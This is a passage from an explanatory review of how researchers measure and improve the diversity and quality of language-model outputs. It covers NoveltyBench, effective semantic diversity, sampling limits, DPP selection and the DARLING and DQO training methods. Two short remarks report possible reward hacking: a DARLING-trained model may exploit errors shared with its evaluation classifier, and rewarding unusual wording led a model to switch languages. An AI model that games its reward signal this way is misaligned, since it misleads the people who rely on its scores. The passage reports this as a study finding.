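If a developer used the reward model to turn the varied model into the repetitive one, *utility* would rise slightly while *distinct* would fall. Researchers should therefore report both scores, so that readers can see the loss of variety. They should also have people rate a sample of the unusual answers to check whether the reward model scores them too low.

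Liu and colleagues propose diversity coverage, which divides the total quality of the distinct answers by the highest possible total and ignores the order of the answers. With the reward model's scores, the repetitive model would get 18% and the varied model 35%, so this measure would reverse the two models' ranking.

However, diversity coverage can score many weak answers higher than fewer good ones. In a test with 50 answers to each of a set of real users' requests, a one-billion-parameter OLMo model scored best overall among 18 models. It averaged 42.6 distinct answers per request, but their average quality was only about 3 out of 10. The quality scores came from the same reward model as NoveltyBench's, so they could be too low for unusual answers.

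### Counting only the good ideas

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only answers that meet a quality standard. In its simplest form, their measure is

effective semantic diversity = different valid answers / all answers

If we keep only those of the six metaphors with a human rating of at least 3.5, three different images remain, or 3/6 = 0.50. If we instead require a reward score of at least 1.5, only the river image remains, or 1/6 = 0.17. The choice of standard therefore matters as much here as it does for NoveltyBench.

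The researchers largely avoided this problem for programs. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs. For stories, the AI judge GPT-4.1-mini rated both quality and similarity.

The table compares models trained on preferences with models trained only on example answers. The effect sizes are differences measured in standard deviations, and positive values mean the preference-trained models scored higher.

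| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity without regard to quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Share of valid programs, or story quality | 0.97 | 2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.77 | 1.54 |

Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models were less diverse (−1.31). They scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked. Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference training makes a set of answers more useful, even though it makes the good answers more alike. This fits the Olmo results, where most of the variety lost on programming tests was among faulty programs.

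The conclusion is less certain for stories. The measure multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of each, so doubling all the quality scores would quadruple the result. A moderate gain in quality can therefore offset a large loss of variety. An AI judge scored both difference and quality, and no readers checked whether the sets of stories felt more varied.

The program results have a different problem. For much of their analysis, the researchers used a pairwise version of the measure, and its printed formula counts a working program and a faulty one as different. A set of 16 identical working programs and 16 faulty ones would therefore score 0.52, while 32 identical working programs would score 0. If the researchers' code follows the formula, the size of the effect for programs is uncertain.

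### Getting more ideas into the pool

Selection can only keep ideas that appear in the sampled answers. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling More, Getting Less* why raising the temperature adds fewer good ideas than one might expect. They took a partly written answer, tried many possible next tokens, let the model finish each version, and had an AI judge decide whether the result was valid.

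They found two obstacles. Models give most of the probability to a few valid tokens, so many other valid tokens almost never appear. The remaining valid tokens are also mixed with invalid ones far down the ranking. Raising the temperature therefore makes both more likely, and a cut-off such as top-p either removes many valid tokens or lets in invalid ones.

Small losses at each step also compound. If a cut-off keeps 95% of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps, only about 8% (0.95^50) of the valid answers remain possible.

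Asking for several answers at once may work better. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for a list of answers with a probability for each, then drawing one from the list according to those probabilities. Liu and colleagues got the most varied set when they asked for all the answers in one prompt rather than one or two at a time. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from the list itself rather than the stated probabilities.

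### Choosing a varied set

A determinantal point process (DPP) chooses a set of answers that are good individually but differ from one another. It gives a set S the probability

P(S) ∝ (product of the answers' qualities) × det(K_S)

where K_S is the table of cosine similarities between the answers. The determinant, det(K_S), is 1 if all the similarities are zero and 0 if two answers are identical. For two answers with similarity s, it is 1 − s².

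Suppose two rivers have a similarity of 0.9, two different images have a similarity of 0.5, and an answer's quality is e^reward. For the three rivers, the determinant is 0.028 and the product of the qualities is 403, and multiplying them gives 11.3. For the best river, the thief and the weaver, the determinant is 0.5 and the product of the qualities is 74, which gives 36.9. The varied set is about three times as likely as the three rivers.

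Doubling all the reward scores reverses this result and makes the three rivers 1.7 times as likely as the varied set. A DPP therefore needs a setting that balances quality against diversity, and researchers need human ratings to know whether the balance is right.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to a pool of sampled answers with a method called PoolDPP. PoolDPP measures an answer's quality by its probability under the language model instead of by a reward score. A common idea can therefore count as a good one, although raising the method's own temperature weakens this effect.

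On school mathematics problems, PoolDPP chose ten solutions per problem. Its most diverse setting raised the logarithm of the determinant from −20.0 under ordinary sampling to −9.6. The chance that at least one solution was right barely changed, from 92.5% to 91.5%, but the share of right solutions fell from 68.2% to 50.2%. Much of the added variety apparently came from wrong solutions.

Another test used ambiguous database requests for which people had written out the valid interpretations. PoolDPP chose three queries from a pool of 200. On average, the pools contained at most 42% of the valid interpretations, and the chosen sets included about half of those. This test compares the answers with interpretations written by people, but it measures how many of them a set covers, not how much people like the set.

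For open-ended text, the researchers measured quality by the model's probability and diversity by the determinant, without ratings from readers. PoolDPP uses these same two quantities to choose answers.

A simpler rule can preserve variety when a system returns only one answer. After removing unusable answers, the system could pick one at random and replace it with the highest-scored answer in the same idea group. If 60% of usable answers are river metaphors, 60% of returned answers would be too, whatever N is. For the six metaphors, the expected human rating would be 3.90, the same as for best-of-6. The rule would not favour better ideas, and it depends on correct grouping, so it would need testing with readers.

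### Rewarding diversity in training

Training can make the model itself more diverse, so even a single answer is less predictable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a method called DARLING in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a classifier groups them by meaning. DARLING multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

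Three of the other five answers differ from the best river metaphor, so its reward becomes 2.1 × 0.6 = 1.26. All five others differ from the thief metaphor, which keeps its reward of 1.2, so the two are now almost level. But the product depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scores. Adding 10 to every original score would give the river metaphor 7.3 and the thief metaphor 11.2.

Li and colleagues compared DARLING with GRPO, a common method that makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their group.

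| Starting model | Training | Ideas in ten answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none added | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Training for reward alone reduced the smaller model's number of ideas by more than half, while DARLING avoided that loss and raised the win rate further. However, GPT-4o judged the wins, and NoveltyBench's classifier counted the ideas. DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human-labelled pairs as NoveltyBench's, so the model may have learned to exploit errors that the two classifiers share.

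One of the paper's examples gives a reason for caution. A user asks for a single online store for a leather wallet, with no explanation. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, its four answers name three different stores, but each adds a long explanation anyway. Two answers name the same store for different reasons, and Li and colleagues count them as meaningfully distinct, though a shopper might not.

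Competition mathematics is a stronger test because the researchers could check the final answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING had an average success rate of 26.9% on one attempt, compared with 23.4% with GRPO. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts was 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO. When the researchers rewarded unusual wording instead of different meanings, the model often switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was.

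*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces DQO, a method that adds the logarithm of a determinant to the reward. In a small test, the researchers asked each model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. The model trained only for reward kept recommending the same city. Rewarding the average distance between answers produced two dominant cities, because two groups that are far apart already have a high average distance. Using the determinant produced the most varied recommendations.

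However, readers in the study by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found that sets of stories from a DQO-trained model were much less diverse than sets from another method, DivLM, but about as good.
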